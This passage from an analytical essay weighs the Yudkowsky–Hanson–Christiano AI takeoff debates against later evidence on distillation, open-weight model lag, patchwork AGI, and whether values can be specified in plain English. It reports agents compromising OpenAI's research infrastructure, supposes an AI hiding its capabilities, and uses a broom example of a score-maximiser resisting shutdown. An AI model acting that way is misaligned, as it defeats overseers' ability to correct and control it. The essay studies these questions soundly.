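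Yudkowsky also thought economic growth was the wrong thing to watch, because regulators might keep useful AI off the market and a deceptive AI might hide what it could do. He mainly expected ordinary growth of about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Economic statistics don't yet favour one view over the other, since the first fast doubling that Christiano expected hasn't begun.

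Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their debate on chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had already used against Hanson to argue that a small change in design can matter enormously. This time he pointed out that the step from monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting apes for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade, whereas AI companies want useful models and would already have made them. Recent history fits Christiano's view better. Reasoning training was about as big an improvement as the field has found in years, and it roughly doubled the pace of progress without producing a machine that could take over the world. Yudkowsky can still argue that nobody has found the change that matters.

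Hanson has changed his view less than either. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he still thought a sudden local takeoff required a long list of unlikely assumptions. Yudkowsky's argument now seems to depend less on speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares tell a story in which an AI gathers money, computers and influence for a long time before it makes itself much smarter.

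### Measuring the part that hasn't happened

We don't yet know whether AI would improve within weeks once it could do all the research by itself. In Anthropic's figures for August 2026, no part of the work had reached AL5, so people were still part of the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described in 2008. They could also interrupt it, which they would not have time to do in a takeoff within hours. On 20 July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

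Several measurements would help before anyone reaches that stage. Developers could randomly choose which researchers get AI tools and compare what those with and without them achieve, instead of asking staff how much faster they feel. They could also vary how many chips a team of AI researchers has for its experiments to estimate the value of a. Outsiders could check whether a second developer has sped up as Anthropic has, and whether Anthropic's line on the index bends upward again or stays straight. These checks will get harder because models are becoming too capable for existing tests. METR could not properly measure Mythos Preview without new tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

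The most direct test would be to let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips and time each doubling of software efficiency. If the doublings took longer and longer, that would support Hanson and Christiano, at least on software. Several in a row that each took less time than the last would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky, but that evidence might come late. At k = 2, if the first doubling took four months, the tenth would come only a little over four months after the third.

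## Whether capability gathers in one system or spreads across many

The speed of a takeoff does not determine whether one project ends up in charge, because several projects could speed up together in a fast takeoff and one could get far ahead over several years in a slow one. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to outgrow the rest of the world, Hanson expected many owners to grow together, and Mahoney expected the general system to be a network that nobody owned. They therefore disagreed about who would build AGI, whether rivals could use one another's progress, how large the leader's advantage would be, and whether any one system could be general by itself.

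### A basement or an industry

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team with a few deep insights builds the AI. Hanson thought this was unrealistic. In their 2011 debate (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky), he compared such teams to the fictional Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities on his own island with a couple of helpers.

OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). About $19 billion of the spending went on research and development, according to the Chinese news outlet 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). That would pay ten programmers $200,000 a year each for 9,500 years. Spending has risen since, and the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion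 This Year* (2026). The teams are large too. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 authors.

Small groups did have some of the insights. Only eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. But they worked at Google, they published the idea, and others needed enormous computers to show how useful it was. Hanson was right about who builds language models. The evidence also favours his view for AGI, but less conclusively, since a small team might still find a method that needs far less money.

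Anthropic now combines the two pictures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October 2026 share filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, backed by roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Yudkowsky's institute hoped to do more or less the same in 2006, on a much smaller scale. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails, which makes sense only if the rivals could succeed too.

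Paul Christiano has argued that the size of these companies changes the question. People used to ask whether a handful of programmers could take over the world, and now they mostly ask whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion. Hanson's point about Captain Nemo has little bearing on the newer question, because such a company has the staff and suppliers that Nemo lacked.

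### Why Yudkowsky thought improvements would stay put

A leader keeps its lead more easily if rivals can't use what it has learned. In December 2008 Yudkowsky argued that they mostly couldn't, because the differences between AI designs were "a tremendous barrier to trading around cognitive content", meaning finished knowledge rather than raw data. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but not a database of what another program had learned from them.

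He thought even two AIs with identical source code would have trouble sharing what they learned. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He expected sharing to get harder as AIs became more sophisticated, before it got easier. Cheap computing power would also make it easier for each AI to learn from the data itself. He applied the same reasoning to improvements in the program itself. In 2011 he said that AI projects looked "a lot like species, which only share genes within a species".

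Yudkowsky made an exception to this forecast for AIs built on one architecture and designed to trade with one another. He also said that improvements would definitely stay within the project that made them if AI projects' designs were still as incompatible at takeoff as they were in 2008.

Hanson didn't expect them to. He replied that new technologies tend to start out in "a dizzying variety of styles" before developers settle on one design that looks obvious in hindsight, as happened with cars after an early period in which some ran on steam. Visionaries try incompatible things, he said, while commercial developers work much harder to match standards. (In the same reply he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Pretraining is uncomfortably close to that.)

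### How models learn from one another

Hanson was right about convergence. Nearly all the leading developers use some version of the Transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that researchers can even average the parameters of two image generators and get a sensible mixture of both. Averaging works when the two started as the same network, so it arguably falls under Yudkowsky's exception.

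Distillation is better evidence against him because it works between different designs. In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). If developers can see the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token x, they train the student to match them by minimising

loss = −Σ P_teacher(x) × log P_student(x)

This is the same cross-entropy that Mahoney used, with the teacher in place of the human. Outsiders usually see only a teacher model's output text, but they can send the teacher many questions, collect the answers, and train the student to predict them like any other text.

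In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model made by another company, Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's own much larger model, R1. The trained model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a recent AIME mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model directly with reinforcement learning, it solved only 47 per cent, and the training took more computing power.

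R1 and the other network had different designs and sizes, so nobody could have copied R1's parameters into it. Yudkowsky was correct about that. But he had also written that AIs would need "a special language designed just for sharing knowledge", and English turned out to be enough.

Hanson was therefore right that learned content can pass between differently designed AIs. How far improvements will keep spreading is less certain. A student model can copy only what its teacher already does, and developers can cut off customers who ask suspiciously many questions. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which its terms of use forbid when the aim is to build a competitor. Developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training data. Even companies that give their models away withhold some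 information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data.

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He thought AI projects with different values were less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists. If improvements stop spreading, it will probably be because companies are hiding them rather than because their designs are incompatible. For now, the evidence leans towards Hanson's view.

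Yudkowsky also thought that sharing wouldn't save us, even if many AIs traded improvements and grew together. People still couldn't install those improvements in their own brains, so he compared humanity to a country "that no one can invest in". Nothing that has happened since supports or weakens that argument, and Hanson could be right about sharing without refuting it.

### How many months the leaders have

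Open-weight models are a useful test of how far capability spreads, because their makers can't take them back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. He used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

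This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so there is no obvious trend.

Open-weight models do worse at hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index to compare the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with the past scores of closed models. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap for two slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most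 of 2025.

Mozilla used METR's data on the length of task that models can complete, and found a lag of 4.4 months. A lag in months can be turned into a ratio of abilities if we know how fast those abilities double:

lead = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

By Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, open models' lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74).

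| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo | general | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | the best at each date | general | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | the best at each date | length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
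| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

Mozilla also found that open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At those rates they would catch up in about eleven months, but such forecasts deserve some suspicion. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking gap on one popular index and found that it reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the result, because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

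The true lead is probably larger than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, even by accident. Raschka's method also leaves out models that companies haven't released, as he acknowledges, and nobody outside the companies knows everything they have. Mythos Preview, for instance, had a restricted release about two months before the public could use Fable 5, a model of the same class. If Mythos Preview would have matched Fable 5's score, Ergo was really about eight months behind.

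Withheld abilities eventually become available. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

The closed developers are close together as well. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch AI's general index in late October, and Google was closer to them than it had been since February. Within three weeks Anthropic had set a new record. But according to the newsletter Interconnects, there are only four substantial providers of closed models, and open models are in "perpetual catch-up". Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the gap could widen if closed developers train their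 models directly on feedback from users, which people who give models away don't receive. Early success would then help a competitor win again, which is one of the conditions Hanson had listed for a large lead.

Not everyone can run a downloadable model, either. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up more than a terabyte even at one byte each. The hardware is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China.

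So far capability has spread to several companies at once, and to open-weight models some months later. Hanson expected this, and it would have surprised someone who thought of AI projects as being like separate species. The evidence on how progress has spread leans towards Hanson, but it leaves open whether a local takeoff will happen, since Yudkowsky expected one only after some AI could do AI research by itself.

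### Mahoney's network, part by part

Yudkowsky was much more accurate about whether one system could be general. In 2008 he wrote that he didn't expect AIs to be "individually highly specialized", able to do everything a human can only when working as a group. He was describing the future he thought Hanson expected, but the description also fits Mahoney's design quite well. A single language model can now discuss pear rust, translate the reply and write the gardener's software without consulting a network of experts. This disproves Mahoney's claim if he meant that broad ability requires many specialists.

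Mahoney's claim could also mean that a full AGI, able to do everybody's job, will be a network. This reading is harder to dismiss, since many of today's systems are teams of agents. A lead agent splits up a job, hands the pieces to other agents, and combines their results. The table compares such a team with his proposed network.

| | Mahoney's network | A typical team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | English, signed, and open to everyone | English and files, private to one user or company |
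| Members | specialists that differ in what they know | often copies of one general model with different instructions and tools |
| Routing | each peer forwards to neighbours that have sent similar messages | the lead agent or the developer decides |
| Reputation | earned from other peers, and worth money | mostly none, since one owner runs every agent |
| Ownership | many people, with no centre | one company usually owns the model |

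Mahoney correctly predicted that machines would send each other messages in ordinary language. This was not obvious in 2011, because programs already had far more exact ways to exchange data.

Routing to experts also exists, but mostly within a single company's models and products. Many large models contain hundreds of small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters at a time. But the experts are trained together and don't correspond neatly to subjects such as law or gardening. Some products also pass requests between whole models. Mozilla notes that Fable 5's benchmark scores come from a deployed system with fallbacks, in which another model sometimes answers.

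Two newer standards come closer to Mahoney's protocol. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents from different makers publish descriptions of their skills, find one another and exchange messages. But neither standard makes agents compete for reputation. Mahoney's design included that competition to deter deception on a hostile network.

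The first advantage Mahoney listed for his network over the existing internet was that people should not have to remember which website or application to use. Instead, he said, we should "just tell the computer what we want". This wish has largely come true, but through products owned by the kind of large companies whose control he had wanted to prevent.

Teams of copies can beat a single agent without being networks of specialists. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead Claude with several helpers scored 90 per cent higher than a single Claude on its own test of research tasks. On a related test of finding hard-to-locate information, the amount of text the agents processed explained about 80 per cent of the differences in performance. Much of a team's advantage therefore seems to come from doing more work at once, which doesn't require specialists.

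### AGI as a patchwork

The most developed recent version of Mahoney's idea is Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). It argues that general intelligence might first appear in a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general alone. Its main reason is that a top model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists that are good enough, and progress will come partly from better ways to send each task to the right specialist.

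Prices give some support to Mahoney's view that capability would spread across many specialists. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a common index and cost 60 per cent as much, and Interconnects expects businesses to use open models increasingly for repetitive work. But cheap models can also be general, so low prices could lead to a mix of large and small generalists instead.

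Tomašev and colleagues use a financial report to illustrate how capability can spread across many agents. One agent assigns the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse them. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone, but in this example that is only because each agent has different tools. A single current model with search, a document reader and a way to run code could do all four jobs.

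The paper presents its argument as a forecast. Its framework is for a future, large-scale network of agents rather than "the present-day ecosystem". Part of its case has dated quickly. Tomašev and colleagues noted in December 2025 that most models failed at software tasks that take a person three hours. A few months later, Mythos Preview could handle much longer tasks, which left less for a patchwork of agents to add. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also treats patchwork AGI as a hypothesis and proposes ways to detect it if it emerges.

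A patchwork of agents might be difficult to detect. Tomašev and colleagues think it could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a better way to distribute tasks. It might have no central coordinator and might hire people for narrow jobs it can't do. They suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general intelligence.

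Identical copies could pass that test too easily. If one agent has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, ten independent attempts and a reliable way to check answers give

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

or an 89 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A fairer test would give a single model the same tools and the same total computing power as the network. If a network with many owners still did far better over a wide range of work, and did worse when its specialists were replaced by copies of one model, that would be good evidence for Mahoney. Until someone finds such a network, the second reading of his claim is open.

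### What a decisive lead would look like

A record score wouldn't show that one project had pulled decisively ahead, because rivals have usually matched such scores within months. A lag in days wouldn't be enough to show it either, because the size of the lead also depends on how fast ability doubles. If it doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 93 days makes the leader about 1.5 times as capable as the follower. In the last section's example of a takeoff with k = 2, the tenth doubling took five days. At that rate, 93 days would allow more than 18 doublings, making the leader about 400,000 times as capable, and it might not matter that the follower was only three months behind.

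Capability would therefore seem to be gathering in one system if one developer's doubling times got shorter over several models in a row while its rivals' did not. The evidence would be stronger if rivals knew what the leader's system could do, had plenty of chips and a year to catch up, and still couldn't match it. Published scores might not show this, since a developer so far ahead could earn more by using its best model itself than by selling access to it. Outside evaluators would have to test unreleased models at several companies at about the same time. If they found doubling times getting shorter at all of them at once, the takeoff would be fast but shared, much as Hanson expected.

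## Whether a machine can be told what we want in plain words

Any company with powerful AI has to get it to do what people want. Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI, expected this to be very hard and often explained why with stories about wishes that go wrong. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4. People told it what they wanted in ordinary English, and it usually did what they meant. Readers of LessWrong began to ask whether MIRI should be more optimistic.

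### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) accepted MIRI's usual defence, that it never thought an AI would fail to understand human values and always expected extra difficulty in getting an AI to care about them. But he thought this defence left out another problem MIRI had worried about, how to write those values down in a form that a machine can use.

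He had in mind a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is, written as U in the usual formula for rational choice. A programmer who had this function could in principle connect it to a powerful planner. An AI that merely understands people doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent when someone asks it a question. MIRI called the search for one the value identification problem, and Barnett collected passages in which MIRI's writers treated it as hard. In 2016, Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

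Barnett argued that GPT-4 had largely solved the problem of telling a machine what we want, because anyone can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's. He thought developers would soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function". He defended the standard of an average person by arguing that Yudkowsky's essay on the burning building was about all the judgements that "you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains.

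Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about any of this. He concluded that MIRI should lower its estimate of the total difficulty, because one of the two problems it had expected to be hard had turned out easier. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

### What MIRI's writers replied

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He distinguished what a machine can predict from what it prefers, and considered prediction easier in theory, however much work it takes in practice. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because a long description is harder to get into a machine's preferences than a single yes or no. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion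 machine, which would need bearings but isn't impossible to build for lack of them.

Barnett protested that he had explicitly said MIRI didn't expect AI to misunderstand people. He was right, but a year later he admitted that careless wording had made the misreading predictable.

Another reader restated the disagreement in terms of information, and Barnett accepted the summary. Yudkowsky's point was that human values take so many bits to describe that no machine will come to pursue them by luck. But a program can now include an instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good, and that instruction takes very few bits. A critic replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the situation,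 whereas a language model can be part of the machine that makes the decision.

A short description may not help much, as another commenter pointed out, because a better model of the world shortens the description of every goal, including the bad ones. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its chance of being the one a machine ends up with. If a good goal takes 1,020 bits and a bad one takes 1,000, the odds against the good one are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. A language model might cut both descriptions by 980 bits, to 40 and 20, but the odds would stay the same. This doesn't show that Barnett was wrong, since nobody knows the real lengths or how strongly training favours simplicity, but he needed to compare the good goal with its rivals.

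Bensinger expected a machine's preferences to be harder to get right than its beliefs. He argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a machine with the wrong preferences. 1a3orn, who had scored the Hanson debate, replied that in training the loss corrects whatever developers choose to penalise, which can include bad behaviour. That seems right about behaviour, although a machine can behave well for the wrong reasons.

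Soares thought Barnett was testing the wrong ability. He considered it easy to work out that you should call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but hard to pick out a target that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it with all its power. Ordinary people can't do that directly, he said, so a machine that matches them hasn't done it. He also thought that choosing a good target was less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the rest was aiming a machine at any target at all.

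Much of this dispute was about what MIRI used to believe, and a talk from before GPT-4 partly supports each side. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, told an audience at Google that most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the result correctly to the part of the machine that chooses actions. He expected systems to learn our values because coding them by hand was impractical. He also raised the idea of simply telling an AI in natural language to follow some moral precept, but set it aside because "precision is a virtue" in software that people's safety depends on. Barnett was therefore right that MIRI treated describing values as a serious problem, and MIRI was right that this had never been the only serious problem.

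It is less clear how much more optimistic MIRI should have become. Yudkowsky said that the central role of language models made success slightly more likely, but that the rise of deep learning made it much less likely, because nobody can read what a trained network has learned. MIRI's overall view has hardly softened. Its paper *The Problem* (2025) says that smarter-than-human AI will cause "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops it this decade.

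### English came first

Barnett suspected that MIRI had found the problem so daunting partly because it expected machines to master English only shortly before they became generally intelligent, too late to help. Bensinger conceded part of this, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general science. He agreed that this should change some of their models of AI.

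An exchange on LessWrong from around 2010 shows that some members expected understanding language to be nearly as hard for a machine as superintelligence. A sceptic could imagine a machine that might someday understand an English sentence, but not a superintelligence that controlled the Earth's destiny. Another member replied that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", much as Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. Yudkowsky wrote, "Well said." Someone else objected that people could once have said the same about chess. The reply was that understanding language, unlike playing chess, implies a general ability.

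In 2023 commenters disagreed about what Yudkowsky had endorsed. The member who made the comparison had added that going from English to controlling the Earth would probably take less than the few decades chess programs needed to go from making legal moves to beating grandmasters. On that timetable the prediction could still come true. It was also about capability, so it is poor evidence that Yudkowsky thought teaching a machine English would make it safe.

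Language models could follow English requests and discuss ethics in 2023, and at the end of 2026 AI still can't do everything that people can. This is not the order MIRI expected, and it weakens Bensinger's 2013 argument about seed AI, because today's developers train a model on a large share of what people have written about right and wrong before they train it to behave in a particular way.

### What people say and what they would want

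As one commenter noticed, part of the disagreement came from different uses of the phrase "human values". Barnett used it to mean what people say when asked what they value or would do. MIRI's writers often used it to mean what people would want after ideal reflection, if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky calls this coherent extrapolated volition.

What people say they want can differ greatly from what they would want if they knew more and thought it through. If a language model were trained only on what Europeans had written by 1700, its answers would probably condone slavery, and those answers might accurately reflect what most of the writers thought. With more knowledge and reflection, the same people might have wanted to abolish slavery, but no survey taken in 1700 would have shown that.

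Developers can test a model on what people say by comparing its answers with people's actual answers, but they have no such answers for what people would say after ideal reflection. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that we haven't imagined most of the borderline cases of a category like "good", and would need "full-fledged moral arguments" to settle them. The commenter who drew the distinction wasn't sure that ideal reflection is a coherent idea, which is a reasonable doubt, since different people might reach different conclusions.

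Soares proposed a rough test of whether a language model could help here. Developers would train it only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next models to propose anything like coherent extrapolated volition, because they would first have to see why a direct answer is inadequate. He preferred to have the machine do what careful people would decide on reflection. He didn't want it to rely on a language model's representation of those people, because small errors in how their reflection was represented could lead to very different futures.

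Barnett accepted that a machine with complete control of the future would need idealised values. But MIRI advised building something less ambitious first, such as a machine that cures cancer without killing the patients. A page on MIRI's approach said aiming for a limited task might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", so its writer still thought such a task very hard to describe. Describing it depends mostly on knowing what ordinary people would say about side effects. GPT-4 was real progress on this, so Barnett had the better argument here.

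### The flooded cauldron

Soares used a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* to show how a modest task can go wrong. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the room. Soares supposed that the broom runs a program that picks whichever action has the highest expected score, and that Mickey has set the score at 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then simply the probability that the cauldron is full:

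expected score = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

After enough trips to the well, the broom is 99.9 per cent sure that the container is full. But there could be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If one more bucket would raise the probability to 99.95 per cent, the broom gains 0.0005 by fetching it and nothing by stopping, so it carries on.

Mickey could subtract 10 points from the broom's score if the room floods. If another bucket has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a flood, adding it lowers the expected score by 1 point and raises it by only 0.0005, so the broom stops adding water. But the broom can still raise its expected score by doing anything else that makes the cauldron slightly more likely to be full, such as guarding it all night in case somebody drinks from it. Mickey has left out most of what he cares about, and a program that maximises its expected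 score will use any spare resources on whatever he did include.

Mickey can't easily switch the broom off either, because stopping lowers its expected score. Soares described an attempted fix that makes the expected score the same whether or not Mickey presses a stop button. This removes the broom's incentive to interfere with the button, but the broom then behaves as if nobody will ever press it, so it would delete the button from its own program as dead code.

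Now suppose Mickey says "Please fill the cauldron" to a robot that runs on a language model. The request is much less precise than the score and leaves the robot more to work out.

| | What the score rewards | What the request leaves the robot to infer |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop | never, while another bucket makes fullness any likelier | when the cauldron looks full |
| Water on the floor | no effect | Mickey doesn't want to mop |
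| The well is dry | water from any source | tell Mickey, or ask before taking the neighbour's |
| Mickey shouts "Stop!" | carrying on, unless it is already certain | stop |

A person would fill in the right-hand column without noticing, and current language models mostly can too. In 2023, Barnett predicted that AI would soon handle tasks like this one without failing dramatically. A year later, he said he thought people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected a general AI that would follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. He said language models don't behave that way.

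Bensinger replied that the story was about how hard it is to define preferences that a machine could maximise without causing harm, and that the broom was never meant to have misunderstood the word "fill". A critic answered that small tasks don't require a machine to maximise anything, since developers can already connect a language model to a robot and have it obey ordinary requests. The critic guessed that MIRI would say this works only until machines make plans that people can't supervise. If so, the cauldron story is evidence about machines built to maximise a written score, and the question is whether powerful AI will come to resemble them.

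### Goals written in prose

Developers now describe in ordinary prose how a model should behave and train it on that description, which is roughly what Soares advised against. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 is about 23,000 words long and contains more explanation of reasons than rules. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For instance, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, puts the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users. In the same document, OpenAI asks models to consider both the wording of a request and the intention behind it.

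The newest of these documents, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), is a 37-page draft. The company intends it to guide its models in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview for *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on it.

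Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a language model's grasp of human morality was of little use, because the values he would want in a powerful machine, such as letting people correct it, aren't ones humans have and so aren't in the training data. A commenter replied that people write about such ideas all the time, and Microsoft has now written another 37 pages about them.

A document does nothing until developers turn it into training. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft in the light of a written principle and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers by the same principles. Developers use these comparisons to train another network, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They adjust it until the scores fit the comparisons according to

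P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 88 per cent. Developers then use these scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Developers often build a reward model by replacing a language model's last step so that it outputs a single number instead of the next token. The reward model therefore starts with what the language model has learned about people. It is probably the closest thing anyone has built to the function Barnett described, although it scores answers rather than states of the world.

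Developers use words like "harm" and "honest" in these documents without defining them exactly, and rely on the model having learned roughly what they mean. None of the documents would have met Soares's demand for precision. The approach instead matches the view of Hibbard and Loosemore, who thought a machine could learn such things from people.

Instructions written in prose also leave gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues generated many requests that force a choice between two worthwhile principles, and gave them to twelve leading models. In more than 70,000 cases, the models' answers differed significantly. In the cases with the most disagreement, OpenAI's models broke their own specification 5 to 13 times as often as usual. Some of the specification's principles contradicted one another in those situations,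 and others were too vague to decide between the possible answers.

### What models fail to infer

Several groups have measured how well models supply what a request leaves out. Yang and colleagues, in *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), removed requirements from developers' instructions and found that models still met 41.1 per cent of the missing ones. But the incomplete instructions were twice as likely as complete ones to produce worse results when the model or wording changed.

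In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one message at a time. Models performed 39 per cent worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. They tended to guess missing details early, commit to an answer, and rely on it too heavily when later messages contradicted the guess.

Models would often have done better to ask than to guess, but they were not very good at asking either. In *UserBench* (2025), Qian and colleagues had them plan trips for simulated travellers who revealed their preferences gradually and indirectly. On average, only 20 per cent of the answers fitted everything the traveller wanted, and even the best models discovered fewer than 30 per cent of the preferences by asking. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, tested agents on 205 requests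 that looked simple but had an unstated requirement, such as protecting somebody's privacy or avoiding an irreversible action, which an agent could discover by exploring its environment first. The best of 16 models passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios.

These figures make models look worse than they are in daily use, because the researchers deliberately hid information and most of the models they tested are now old. But requests with many unstated conditions are hard even for a model that is good at guessing each one. If a model gets each condition right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy every condition 86 per cent of the time when there are three, but only 36 per cent of the time when there are twenty.

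For everyday intentions, the evidence leans towards Barnett and, before him, Hibbard and Loosemore. Models that fail these tests behave like a hasty assistant who asked too few questions, and hardly ever like the broom. The point isn't settled, because a model that misses half the hidden catches still needs someone to check its work.

### When a machine searches much harder

Soares's objection was about a machine that pushes a description of our values to its limits, which everyday requests don't test. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate its judgements. Then they had a language model write n answers, picked the one that a small reward model scored highest, and checked what the large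 one made of it. The true gain followed the formula

true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

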